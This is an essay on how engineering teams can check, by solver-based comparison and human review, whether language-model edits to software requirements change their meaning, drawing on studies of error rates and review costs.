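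Engineers used this kind of comparison before language models could do the translating. In *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022) worked on requirements for the software that controls a civilian aircraft engine. They wrote the requirements for FRET, a NASA tool, in a restricted English with fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and response. FRET automatically translates this English into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". The 42 requirements repeated nine definitions, such as what counts as a sensor fault, a total of 132 times. The team moved each definition into its own requirement, so that changing it later would take only one update, and ended up with 39 requirements.

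To check that this had not changed the meaning, they compared 30 of the requirements with their originals in Spot, a program that tests whether temporal-logic formulas are equivalent. Twenty-four were equivalent, and the other six had become stricter. For example, a requirement about how fast the engine settles now also covered overshoot and steady-state error, which neighbouring requirements had covered before. The meaning of the full set had not changed. A check that compares requirements one by one would therefore have sent a fifth of these sound edits to a person, who would have had to read the neighbouring requirements to approve them.

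The team also had to replace detailed terms with true-or-false variables before Spot could compare the formulas. A wrong number inside a term would go undetected if somebody gave the old and new terms the same variable.

### What a language model adds to the method

FRET needs requirements written in its own restricted English, and Luckcuck and colleagues considered the comparison almost impossible for ordinary prose. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model to do the translation. ("Neurosymbolic" systems combine a neural network with exact logical reasoning.) Their system, VERIMED, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine into formulas and a solver called Z3 to compare them. They fixed a vocabulary of 85 variables in advance, such as whether the alarm is active. Every translation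 must use these names, because a solver would treat "volume" in one formula and "amount infused" in another as different quantities even when they mean the same thing.

The researchers then wrote a faulty version of each requirement by hand, changing a limit, weakening a trigger or substituting the wrong action. VERIMED translated the faulty sentences and detected 63 of the 64. The one it missed had a changed value that the vocabulary could not express. In a separate test, the solver distinguished 249 of 256 altered requirements from the originals.

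None of the 64 faults made the specification contradict itself, not even one that reversed a requirement for disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. A program that looked for contradictions in the edited document alone would have found none of the faults, so a team needs to keep the original and compare the edited version with it.

These are high catch rates, but the researchers invented the faults, and 58 of the 64 involved a limit or a change of operating mode. A model's accidental changes may be harder to detect. Hall and Eiers also did not test how often VERIMED flags harmless edits written by people or models. The closest evidence is a test in which the model turned its formulas into sentences and then back into logic. All 64 dialysis requirements kept their meaning, as did 135 of 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers. The nine failures included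 dropped "else" branches and mixed-up alarm settings. A false-alarm rate of about 6% would be acceptable, but an engineer's prose is probably harder to translate than sentences generated from formulas.

VERIMED also checks for requirements that were already ambiguous. It translates each sentence into a formula five times and uses the solver to check whether the formulas are equivalent, as they should be if the sentence is clear. Twelve of the 64 requirements failed this check. Two of them set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and the translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200.

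When the translations disagree like this, the original sentence has no single meaning to preserve, so an editing tool could ask a person about it before judging the edit. VERIMED has the model reword the sentence until all five translations agree, then shows the result to the user. This worked for all 12 sentences, but it only made them clear to the model, so a person still has to say whether the customer wanted that reading.

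### When the translation itself is wrong

A solver proves a result about two formulas, so if the model mistranslated a sentence, the proof concerns a requirement that nobody wrote. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested how often models mistranslate requirements. They gave 15 requirements from the PURE collection to six models, ran each model five times on each requirement, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The sample was small and deliberately included hard cases, and newer models have since replaced GPT 5-mini and GPT 5.2, so the rates for an ordinary specification today could be considerably better.

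The most common translation error, with 32 instances, was leaving out part of the requirement. An omission in the translation can hide the same omission in an edit. If an edit deletes "unless manual mode is active" from the cabin-pressure sentence, and the model overlooks that phrase when it translates the original, both versions produce the same formula. The solver then gives a false approval, a verdict that the meaning is the same when it is not.

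If the model mistranslates only one of the two sentences, the check usually raises a false alarm. At 83% accuracy, about 31% of pairs would contain at least one wrong translation if errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a model translating two similar sentences will tend to make the same mistake in both. This means fewer false alarms but more false approvals.

One requirement in the study permitted a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the models' formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula required the override to be permitted when neither condition applied but did not forbid it when one did, so a system that always allowed the override would satisfy the formula. Four of the six models got this requirement wrong in all five attempts, so checking repeated translations for disagreement may not reveal such an error.

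The formula for the cabin-pressure requirement has a similar gap. It neither requires nor forbids the controller to close the valve in manual mode. If the customer wrote "unless" to keep the valve under the crew's control, the formula is too weak. The solver would still detect an edit that deleted the exception, but it would accept one that explicitly allowed the controller to close the valve in manual mode.

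Newcomb and Ochoa advise people to inspect "if ... then" formulas especially carefully when the requirement is complex. Nearly all conditional requirements become such formulas, so a team that followed this advice strictly would return much of the work to its engineers. Newcomb and Ochoa also suggest giving the model the list of facts in advance, since 29 of the errors they counted involved a badly formulated fact. VERIMED's vocabulary provides such a list, but somebody has to write it, and Hall and Eiers leave automating that step to future work.

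VERIMED also has trouble with time. Its formulas describe the machine's current state, so they can only approximate a rule that the pump stops and stays stopped. VERIMED could therefore miss an edit that turns a deadline into a waiting time. FRET's temporal logic can express the difference, provided the translation is right.

### Two systems that decide what people see

Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes how a commercial tool decides when to question the user about a requirement. Kiro's AI agents write software from requirements in EARS form, and the analysis is an optional step before design begins. A model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver groups the equivalent translations. Kiro then calculates the "semantic entropy", which measures how widely the translations are spread across different meanings. If it is low, Kiro accepts the most common translation.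 If it is very high, Kiro discards the translations and the requirement needs rewording. If it is in between, the model has usually found a few competing readings, and Kiro sends the user a question.

In one example, a property platform must "remove the record" when an owner deletes a property. Kiro asks the user whether the record should be deleted entirely or only hidden and kept for audits. In each question Kiro asks, one answer keeps the requirement as it is and the other changes it. The user never sees a formula and spends a few seconds answering something that only a person can know. Kiro also lets a language model choose the answer, which saves those seconds but loses the main benefit of asking a person.

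The riskier step comes earlier, when a model "refines" vague requirements to make them worth translating. In the same example, it turns five statements about deletion into eight. One of the new statements prevents the deletion of a property with active leases. That may be a good rule, but the owner asked only for a way to remove properties they no longer manage, so the rule is invented until the owner agrees to it. The solver then analyses the eight statements, and it will not flag an invented rule as a contradiction if the rule is consistent with the other seven.

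Kiro can also raise false alarms because specifications leave out what everybody knows. Nobody writes down that a customer cannot cancel an order before placing it, so the solver may report a conflict that could never occur. To reduce this, Kiro repeatedly prompts a language model for such background facts and keeps the ones that recur. Kiro's team considers better models of each field the biggest opportunity for improvement.

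The German Aerospace Center's pipeline relies less on language models. In *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues first tried to use a model to process whole documents, follow the links between them and assess their content. The prompts became too long, processing was slow and expensive, and the model hallucinated more. They therefore used ordinary code for every task it could handle, such as finding duplicate requirement numbers, references to nonexistent parent requirements, and system requirements that no subsystem requirement refers to. They use language models only to check short extracts for ambiguous or untestable requirements.

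The findings go into a queue sorted by type and severity. A reviewer accepts, edits or dismisses each one, and the system records the decision and the reason for it. When a reviewer changes a requirement, the code rebuilds the links between documents. Rebuilding them after an AI edit too would reveal any requirement that had lost its parent.

The team tested the pipeline on 225 synthetic requirements for a fictional space mission. The code found all four duplicate numbers, although an earlier step had failed to extract 7 of the 225 requirements correctly. The models differed mainly in how readily they flagged ambiguity. DeepSeek v3.1 missed 15 ambiguous requirements and raised 31 false alarms, while Llama 3.3 70B missed 60 and raised only 5. Ben Slimene and colleagues prefer DeepSeek's behaviour during drafting, because a missed problem carries more risk than an extra flag. They found that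 the models agreed with one another and with the reference labels enough to be used for triage, but not enough to accept requirements without human review. The pipeline looks for defects in one version of a document rather than comparing two, so these results are only weak evidence of how well it would detect a change in meaning.

Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) also recommends combining automated inspection with human approval. In November 2026 it published *AI時代の要求管理ハンドブック*, a handbook of requirements management for the age of AI. According to a report in 日本時事新聞, *「AIが迷ったら人に回す」を要件に IPAが要求管理の手引き公開* (2026), the handbook recommends treating requirements drafted by AI as candidates. AI can produce and inspect them, but people should confirm the meaning and give formal approval. This is stricter than letting a program approve edits by itself.

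### When a review pays for itself

Whether a person should read a particular edit depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the edit is wrong, *h* the reviewer's catch rate, *L* the loss if a wrong edit gets through, and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the team pays *c*, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* on average. The review is worth its cost if

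> *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

A review that takes six minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $10. If 8% of edits contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, review saves money when an uncaught error would cost more than $10 ÷ (0.08 × 0.6), or about $208, which is roughly two hours of the engineer's time. The source for the 8% rate appears below with the other measured rates.

The repair times from the previous section fall on both sides of this threshold. At Bosch, an error that survived until system test added at least 15 hours of repair work, or $1,500. In the smaller projects that Menzies and colleagues examined, the difference was 11 minutes, or about $18. By this measure, reading every edit would save money at Bosch but lose money in the small projects. The formula slightly overstates the value of reviews because it leaves out the time a team loses when a reviewer rejects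 a sound edit.

An automated check helps by separating edits that are probably wrong from those that are probably sound. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 edits, 80 of them wrong, a check that flags 90% of the wrong edits and 10% of the sound ones would flag 164 edits, 72 wrong and 92 sound.

| | People read every edit | People read only flagged edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits read | 1,000 | 164 |
| Wrong edits among them | 80 | 72 |
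| Errors caught, at a 60% catch rate | 48 | about 43 |
| Errors left in the specification | 32 | about 37 |
| Cost of reading | $10,000 | $1,640 |

The team saves $8,360 and lets about five more errors through. Of the 37 errors that remain, the check missed only 8. People read the other 29 and missed them, so a second reader for the flagged edits would be a good use of the savings. If that reader catches just over one in six of the errors the first one missed, fewer than 32 remain, and the team has still read only 328 edits. Two engineers may overlook the same subtle changes, but one in six is a modest target. The solver's examples might also help by showing reviewers where to look, as in "pressure falls in manual mode and the valve stays open."

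A team can also use the formula to decide when to review only the flagged edits. About 44% of flagged edits are wrong, so reading them pays if a missed error costs more than $38. About 1% of the 836 unflagged edits are wrong, so reading those pays only if a missed error costs more than roughly $1,740. Reading only the flagged edits is cheapest when the cost is between these two amounts. A project with Bosch's repair costs falls within this range, near the top.

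All of this depends on the assumed rates. If the check flagged 20% of sound edits, as a strict comparison would have done with the engine requirements, people would read 256 edits, still only a quarter of the total. A more serious problem is that a check may miss some kinds of error more than others. A check that flags 90% of wrong edits overall could miss every changed deadline because its logic cannot represent time, and the deadlines may be the most expensive errors in the batch.

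For safety-critical requirements, the potential loss is large enough to justify reading unflagged edits too. If a missed error costs $1 million, reading an unflagged edit costs $10 and prevents an expected loss of about $5,700. Leaving such edits unread would be justified only if fewer than one in 60,000 were wrong, which in this example means the check would have to flag more than 99.98% of wrong edits. VERIMED's result of 249 out of 256 is consistent with a true rate from 94.5% to 98.7%, and proving a rate above 99.98% would take many thousands of test cases. Hall and Eiers warn against using their results in safety-critical applications without independent expert review.

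An automated check can still help with these requirements even if an engineer reads every edit. Suppose a second engineer also reads the 164 flagged edits in the batch of 1,000 and catches 60% of the errors the first missed in them. About 15 errors then remain instead of 32, and the total amount of reading rises by 16%.

Most specifications contain both kinds of requirement, and a team can use a different review policy for each. It cannot know beforehand whether a copyedit will be dangerous, but it usually knows which requirements control a valve and which set the colour of a menu. It can have an engineer read every edit to the first kind and use the check to select which edits to the second kind need human review.

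## The case for judging AI edits against engineers' own drafts

A third view is that a team should ask whether the edited text is better than what its engineers write unaided, and should review it no more heavily than a colleague's draft. Comparing an edit with the original treats the original as the standard, but a person wrote the original, often in a hurry, and it may be vague, incomplete or wrong. If nobody edits it, the developers will build from it anyway.

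Suppose developers would misread 12 of the 100 requirements in a specification. A model edits all 100, clears up 9 of those 12 and changes the meaning of 5 others. An engineer who compares the old and new sentences finds five new errors and may well stop using the model, even though the edits have reduced the number of requirements that developers would get wrong from 12 to 8. If an engineer had made the same edits, the team would probably have corrected the five mistakes and appreciated the rest of the work.

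The formula for when a review is worth doing fits this view, because it doesn't depend on who made the edit. If models and colleagues make errors equally often, reviewers notice the same share of them, and the errors do equal damage, then a review is worth doing for both or for neither. The argument depends on all three being equal.

### How flawed human drafts are

The best evidence that people write poor requirements comes from a study based on a help desk in a Danish government department. In *User Story Quality in Practice*, Kuhail and Lauesen (2022) gave IT practitioners a four-page report on the help desk's problems and asked them to specify a better system. Most of the eight replies consisted of user stories, which are one-sentence requirements of the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". On average, the replies covered a third of the 30 needs and wishes in the report,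 and the best covered 13.

Some of the practitioners also invented content. The help desk staff sometimes all moved to second-line support without noticing that nobody was left to answer the phone. The practitioner with the best coverage addressed this by writing a requirement on behalf of a manager, which the help desk didn't have. Another wrote that users wanted a reference number for each request, which, in Kuhail and Lauesen's experience, users hate.

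Two details weaken the argument that people should approve edits because they can ask the customer. Kuhail and Lauesen invited the practitioners to ask questions, and none did. When asked later, all the practitioners said their replies covered every issue in the report.

These practitioners might have done better on a real project, since they had no customer waiting and user stories are supposed to start a conversation. Lauesen also advocates a rival way of writing requirements and had used it for the same help desk years earlier. The two researchers themselves scored that version as covering 29 of the 30 needs, but Lauesen had also interviewed the staff and written the report.

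Wording faults are common in company documents too. Lucassen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Agile Requirements*, ran a checking tool on 1,023 user stories, nearly all from software companies based in the Netherlands. On average, the tool flagged at least one defect in 56% of a company's stories. About 28% of the flags were false alarms, and the largest group concerned stories whose format differed from the rest of the set. A model can easily fix such faults, but fixing them may not help anyone much. Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt the Object to the Subject*, contrast two earlier studies of the passive voice in requirements. The passive voice greatly affected the work of students who were new to the requirements, but it was practically harmless at a company whose staff knew what the sentences meant. Such readers gain little from a tidier sentence, so even a low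 risk of changing its meaning may outweigh the benefit.

### Early comparisons of whole drafts

The first researchers to compare models with people mostly had both write requirements from scratch. In *Using LLMs in Software Requirements Specifications*, Krishna, Gaur and colleagues (2024) found that functional requirements written by ChatGPT and the open model CodeLlama scored higher for correctness than a human-written set but lower for clarity. The human author did better on design constraints and external interfaces.

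Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, asked 50 people to describe software they wanted, then gave each description to GPT-4 and to a freelancer, who had one hour to write requirements from it. Without knowing which were which, participants rated GPT-4's requirements 8.45 out of 10 for alignment with their idea and the freelancers' 7.35. Ratings of completeness did not differ significantly. The freelancers could not ask questions, which removes much of the advantage of hiring a person. The researchers' own company paid for the study. Hymel and Johnson still expect human experts to validate and refine what a model drafts.

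People also struggle to tell the two kinds of text apart. *ReqBrain* (2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators judged 136 requirements written by a model specially trained for the task and took 65 of them for human work. This gives some support to equal treatment, because the style of such requirements is no reason for extra suspicion. It also means that reviewers can't rely on style to spot errors.

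A model that writes from nothing has no original to distort, so none of this is evidence about editing.

### Revisions judged by the people who wrote the originals

Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues came closer in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (January 2026), a study of 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany. Each participant wrote five user stories for a new development environment, the program used for writing and testing code. A moderator then gave GPT-4o the stories, along with the participant's age, education and experience, and instructed it to make the stories clearer and more complete. The participants compared each of the 130 revisions with their original on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better".

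Participants preferred the revisions on all four dimensions: alignment with what they had meant, readability, clarity of the reasoning and lack of ambiguity. Nobody rated any revision "much worse". Mircea and colleagues also took the median of each participant's five ratings on each dimension, and none fell below "equal". Alignment improved somewhat less than the other three, which suggests that GPT-4o was better at improving the wording of a sentence than at working out what its author meant.

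These judges knew what the original requirements were for, which gave them a great advantage over the practitioners who ranked ImReq's rewrites of strangers' requirements. In 43% of cases, they said the revision had added something they considered important but had not written down. The third view is most persuasive here, because a check that only compares sentences would flag every one of these additions as a possible invention. But the participants could accept the additions only because the needs were their own. An engineer reviewing a customer's requirement would have to ask the customer whether an addition was a forgotten need or an invented one.

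The participants judged that 7 of the 130 revisions (5%) introduced factual or logical errors. That figure probably leaves out some meaning changes, because the question was about errors that a revision introduced. Asked separately, 6 of the 26 participants reported that at least one revision had lost an important detail, and nine comments about weaknesses mentioned lost meaning or focus. These complaints are compatible with the favourable medians, because a participant could rate two of five revisions "worse" and still have a median of "better".

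Experienced participants reported most of the errors. The 10 participants Mircea and colleagues classed as experienced judged 50 revisions and reported six errors (12%), while the other 16 judged 80 revisions and reported one (about 1%).

One explanation is that GPT-4o made more errors in the experienced participants' requirements. People who have used development environments for years may ask for specialised features that a model gets wrong, while beginners ask for features found in most product descriptions. The other explanation is that errors were about equally common in both groups, but the experienced participants were better at noticing them. Mircea and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because the experienced participants also noticed useful additions more often.

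If they are right, there were many more than seven errors. At the experienced group's rate of 12%, the other group's 80 revisions would have contained nine or ten errors, but its members noticed only one. The total would then be about 16 errors in 130 revisions, or more if the experienced participants also missed some.

Chance could also explain part of the difference. If the 130 judgments were independent, at least six of the seven errors would fall in the experienced group by chance about once in 77 tries. But each person judged five revisions, so the judgments were not independent, and two dissatisfied participants could account for all six of that group's errors.

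Both explanations weaken the case for lighter review. If AI edits to experts' requirements contain more errors, the overall error rate of 5% underestimates the rate for a specification that experts wrote. If beginners overlook errors, a team cannot give the review to whoever is free. Mircea and colleagues conclude that models should complement people, not replace them, and they leave the final judgment on each requirement to the person who wrote it.

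The study also compared GPT-4o's revisions only with first drafts, not with a human editor's revisions. A colleague asked to improve the same 130 user stories might have earned equally good ratings. The participants knew that an AI had written the revisions, which could have raised or lowered their ratings.

### AI and human versions of the same requirements

Roßkothen and colleagues did include human editors, because the 249 requirements they used to test their conversion system already had human-written versions in MASTeR form. Those versions came from Großer, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), who had studied how well different templates work.

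In the checking loop, a second model criticises each rewrite and the first model then tries again. A grammar-based program also checks whether each sentence fits the template. The program alone raises too many false alarms, so the second model has to confirm and explain any fault the program finds. The filter that guards against invented values is another prompt, which has a model judge whether the rewriting model could act on each comment, given the source requirement.

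Five requirements specialists at Vector Informatik, the automotive supplier that worked with the team, then rated the results. For each requirement, they saw the original and five conversions, four from models and one from the students and researchers who had worked on the earlier study. Nobody told them that one was human-written. They sorted each conversion by how much work it would save, which gave 103 ratings per source.

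| Who converted the requirement | Acceptable as it stands | Needs a few seconds' work | Useful as a draft | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with the checking loop | 57 | 11 | 19 | 16 |
| Qwen3 alone | 49 | 21 | 22 | 11 |
| A smaller Qwen3 reasoning model, alone | 40 | 24 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5 with the checking loop | 41 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Students and researchers | 53 | 18 | 17 | 15 |

Qwen3, an open model, did about as well as the people. Working alone, it produced conversions that were usable as they stood or after a few seconds' work in 68% of cases and no help in 10.7%. The human figures were 69% and 15%, so 31% of the human conversions also weren't usable without more than a few seconds' work.

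The checking loop barely changed the average rating of Qwen3's conversions. It raised the number that the specialists would accept unchanged from 49 to 57, but also the number that were no help from 11 to 16. Roßkothen and colleagues did not test the filter separately, so how many invented values it prevented is unknown. GPT-5 was the only model whose conversions the specialists rated significantly worse than the human ones overall. The team had developed the workflow mainly with Qwen3, so the prompts may have suited that model better. A company that changes models therefore can't assume that the old ratings still apply, even if the new model is generally stronger.

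Human editors did clearly better than the models on requirements that the humans had split in two. Their versions averaged 1.65 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), compared with 2.20 for the best model versions. This makes sense, since an editor who splits a requirement must decide which conditions belong to which half, as with the alert and the valve in the cabin example. But the analysis included only 20 such requirements, and the advantage disappeared for those split into three or more, where the human versions averaged 2.24 and Qwen3's with the loop averaged 2.03. The human lead should have grown there if understanding the system were the whole explanation.

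The human editors were also an odd standard for "engineers' own drafts" because they knew the template and worked in a process that included review, but had not worked on the projects. An engineer from the project would know more about each requirement's purpose and probably less about MASTeR. Großer and colleagues found that most of their 43 participants, mainly students, needed training and expertise even to understand requirements in template form. So the comparison may overstate how well ordinary engineers fit sentences to a template and understate how well they preserve the meaning.

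A useful conversion is also not necessarily a faithful one. If a conversion of the cabin requirement dropped "unless manual mode is active", a specialist could restore the phrase within seconds, so this dangerous version would count among the usable 68%. A faithful conversion that used the template badly might be rated no help, and the specialists gave no reasons for low ratings. They were judging public requirements from other people's projects, such as an electronic voting system. If they missed a lost condition, they may have accepted the conversion as it stood.

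Roßkothen and colleagues recommend that people still check the more complex requirements, even in an otherwise automatic process. They also cite Okamoto and Kusumoto (2025), who had models restructure whole specifications and found that a fifth of the requirements they checked were not preserved.

### Whether a score could replace the specialists

A company would save time if a program could predict which conversions its specialists would like. Roßkothen and colleagues tested several scores by measuring each one's rank correlation with the specialists' ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the ratings put the conversions in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

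The best single score, at 0.45, was a version of BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of two texts by their meaning in context. A score based on whether the AI chose the same template pattern as the human editor reached 0.37. A weighted mixture of four scores reached 0.50, but the team found the weights by trying every combination on the same data, so the mixture would probably do worse on new requirements.

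All the scores became less reliable as requirements became more complicated. For requirements that human editors had split into three or more, correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, and only the highest was statistically significant. Predictions would be most useful for these requirements, because people take longest to check them.

These scores have a more basic limitation for a team that adopts the third view, because they require a human conversion of the same requirement to compare with the model's. A team that already had one would not need the model's. The human version also serves as the right answer, although the specialists placed 31% of those versions in the lower two categories, so a model can lose points for differing from a poor conversion. The scores are useful for choosing between models on an old project, but an engineer can't use them to determine whether a new edit is safe.

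### When people like a text that has changed

The studies by Mircea and colleagues and by Roßkothen and colleagues depend on ratings, as do ImReq's blind rankings. Unterbusch and colleagues, who include Mircea, found that ratings can be insensitive to faults that are certainly present. They asked 31 practitioners to describe a system they worked on, and GPT-5.5 immediately generated requirements for it. The model then added requirements smells to some of them. These are wordings that suggest a possible defect, and they included subjective adjectives, optional parts and weak verbs. Two of the researchers confirmed that every smell was present.

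The practitioners rated how confident they felt about doing their usual work from each requirement. The smells made no detectable difference, but requirements that resembled the practitioners' own work got higher ratings. This shows that a high rating can reflect familiar content more than sound wording, so an edit that replaced a project's real exception with a more usual one might be rated very well. It doesn't prove that the practitioners would have missed a reversed condition, because smells are often harmless and nobody had asked the practitioners to look for faults.

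In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) directly compared how much people and models change a text when they edit it, though outside software. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written and then revised in 2021 after feedback from an expert, and gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Measured by embeddings, the models' revisions were much further from the first drafts than the students' own revisions were, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

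One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for such cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation. In a requirement, these edits to one sentence would reverse its meaning, change how binding it is and add content the engineer did not write.

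This is a reason not to assume that models and people change meaning equally often, but it can't provide an error rate for requirements. An essay gives an editor far more freedom than a sentence with a fixed template, all three models were small and cheap, and embeddings reflect changes in style as well as meaning. In a separate trial with 100 people, those who had GPT-4o mini write much of their essay found the result less creative and less like their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written without AI.

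### What the same review as a colleague's would involve

Reviewing a model's edits the way a colleague's are reviewed would still be a lot of work in many companies. Bosch and aircraft makers, for example, already review the requirements their own engineers write. A team could use this argument to skip reviewing AI edits only if it also lets its engineers change the specification without review.

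Teams also usually read a new employee's drafts more closely than those of someone who has worked on the valve controller for ten years, because the experienced engineer has a record of past work. A model starts without such a record on the project, and may lose any record it builds when the provider replaces it. A reviewer can also ask a colleague why the deadline moved and learn about a conversation with the customer. A model can produce an explanation too, but if it saw only the sentence, its explanation cannot include anything the customer said.

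If a model and an engineer both get 5% of their edits wrong, each edit is equally worth reading, even though the model's 3,000 edits contain 150 errors and the engineer's 60 contain three. But one person may have to read all 3,000, and a tired reviewer catches fewer errors. In that case, equal error rates would no longer justify reviewing the model's and the engineer's edits in the same way.

In a fair test, a project's engineers and a model would edit the same requirements. People who knew what each requirement was for would then look for changes in meaning, without knowing who had made each edit. This would combine the strengths of the two main studies. The judges in Mircea and colleagues' study knew the intended meaning, but there were no human editors. Roßkothen and colleagues did include human editors, but used judges who could not know what the requirements were meant to say. If the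 two error rates were equally high, it would make sense to review the engineers' edits more carefully too.

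## How often AI edits change or lose requirements

The 8% error rate in the cost calculations above was measured, but only roughly. In *Semi-Automated Requirement Refactoring for INCOSE Guideline Compliance*, Feneberger and Plösch (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to repair requirements, then checked how often its suggestions changed the meaning.

They noticed that a model told only to improve requirements fixes some faults but introduces others, including redundant or incorrect information. Their tool therefore works from the rules in INCOSE's guide and sends the engineer a question when a requirement is ambiguous or lacks information. If the cabin-pressure requirement said that the valve must close "quickly", the engineer could supply a time limit so that the model would not have to invent one.

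To test the tool, Feneberger and Plösch labelled 75 requirements by hand with the INCOSE rules each one broke. The tool reduced the average number of broken rules per requirement by 59%. The researchers found no change of meaning in 92% of its suggestions, so the other 8% changed it.

That 8% has a wide margin of error, and the abstract doesn't give the number of suggestions it is based on. If there was one suggestion for each of the 75 requirements, six changed the meaning, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) is 4% to 16%. With 300 suggestions, it would be about 5% to 12%.

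This uncertainty may not change the decision to review edits. In the earlier example, reading every edit saved money if a missed error cost more than $208. That threshold would be $417 at an error rate of 4% and $104 at 16%. A missed error cost at least $1,500 at Bosch and about $18 in the small projects, so at any of these error rates, reading every edit would save money at Bosch but not in the small projects.

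More importantly, the 8% is a share of suggestions, not requirements. A requirement that breaks several rules may receive several suggestions, each of which could change its meaning. If every requirement received three suggestions and errors were independent, 22% of requirements would change in meaning.

It is also unclear what should count as a change. Suppose the engineer answers the tool's question and "quickly" becomes "within 2 seconds". The new requirement excludes some valves that the old one arguably allowed, so strictly speaking its meaning has changed, but the engineer wanted the change. A study that counts edits like this will report a higher rate than one that counts only changes nobody approved.

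Participants in Mircea and colleagues' study reported errors in only 7 of 130 revisions by GPT-4o, even though it couldn't ask them questions, which should make a model do worse. They probably missed some errors, judging by the gap between experienced and inexperienced participants. The two studies are compatible with an error rate of 5% to 10% for edits to single requirements, but neither establishes it.

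### Requirements lost from restructured documents

When a model reorganizes a whole specification, it can also lose requirements. In *Towards the Automatic Restructuring of Software Requirements Specifications to Conform to Standards*, Okamoto and Kusumoto (2025) used simple prompts to have a language model convert specifications with any structure into the one that standard 29148 and its predecessor, IEEE 830, recommend. The converted documents contained about 80% of the items that the standard structure requires, but they did not keep all the information in the originals.

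Roßkothen and colleagues, summarizing the same work, report that 20% of the manually checked requirements were not retained. This figure is the share of the original requirements missing from the new document. The 80% figure is the share of the standard's list that the new document covers, so the two measure different things even though they add up to 100%.

A document can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the standard calls for a section on performance, and the original contains twelve performance requirements. If the model writes the section but keeps only one of them, the item counts as present even though eleven requirements are gone. A model could also keep every requirement and still leave a fifth of the standard's items empty because the original never covered them. In that case, a score of 100% for covering the standard would mean the model had invented the missing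 content.

The 20% figure is less certain. Okamoto and Kusumoto's abstract confirms that information was lost but doesn't say how much, so the figure depends on Roßkothen and colleagues' account of the paper. Their wording suggests that it comes from a separate count, but misreading the 80% as a retention rate would also give 20%. It is reasonable to conclude that omissions were common enough to matter with a 2025 model and simple prompts, but the 20% figure is too uncertain to use for project planning.

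Okamoto and Kusumoto recommend considering, when writing prompts, how sections relate to each other and whether the document stays about the same size. The advice about size suggests that the model condensed the text as it reorganized it. A team can check for this by comparing the document's length before and after the edit. If a 40-page specification comes back as 25 pages, some requirements are probably missing.

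### Errors in converting requirements to a template

*Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi) shows in more detail what goes wrong when a model fits requirements to a template. The researchers used 98 requirements from ARINC 653, a standard for the operating systems that run aircraft software. In earlier work, people had converted these into 146 requirements, each with exactly one action and any number of conditions. The researchers had GPT-5.4 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, convert the same 98, then used a script to compare the results with the human versions.

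The study's 138 experiments allow a good comparison of prompts, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests because they all draw on the same 98 requirements. The researchers tried 23 ways of prompting with each of three models on two sets of requirements, one about handling errors and one about communication between processes.

A conversion has three stages, and the script scores each of them. The table gives GPT-5.4's results with the most successful prompt.

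| Stage | What can go wrong | Correct, error handling | Correct, communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the requirement | Too many or too few requirements, or one that still has several actions | 71% | 82% |
| Choosing a pattern for each condition and action | For example, a "while" condition where the human version has "when" | 85% | 89% |
| Filling in the pattern | A wrong subject, verb, object, parameter or value | 67% | 78% |

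Darif and colleagues combine these three shares into overall scores of 0.75 and 0.83, weighting the first stage at 20% and the others at 40% each. These scores overstate the quality of the output because the script scores each stage only on what was correct at the stage before. Multiplying the three shares suggests that roughly 40% of the output for error handling and 57% for communication was correct at every stage.

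Much of the rest may be harmless. The script marks a slot as wrong if the model wrote "error" where the human version has "detected error", and GPT-5.4 lost points for using the passive voice. Some of these differences matter, though, since a system cannot respond to an error it has not detected. The script also ignores optional details, which in this template would include a phrase such as "within 2 seconds", so a conversion could lose a deadline and still get full marks. The scores therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on changes of meaning.

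The small models often invented details when the prompt included a structured description of the system's concepts. One original requirement was for buffers and blackboards, two mechanisms for passing messages, to support communication between multiple source and destination processes. Llama turned this into a requirement to set a buffer's maximum number of messages to a valid value whenever a process uses such a mechanism. The result is plausible for an avionics specification, but it adds a setting that isn't in the original and drops the need to connect several processes.

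Llama's rewrite breaks the prompt's instruction not to change the meaning or add unnecessary conditions. It does follow another instruction, which was to make requirements verifiable where possible by replacing a condition or action with a parameter and its value.

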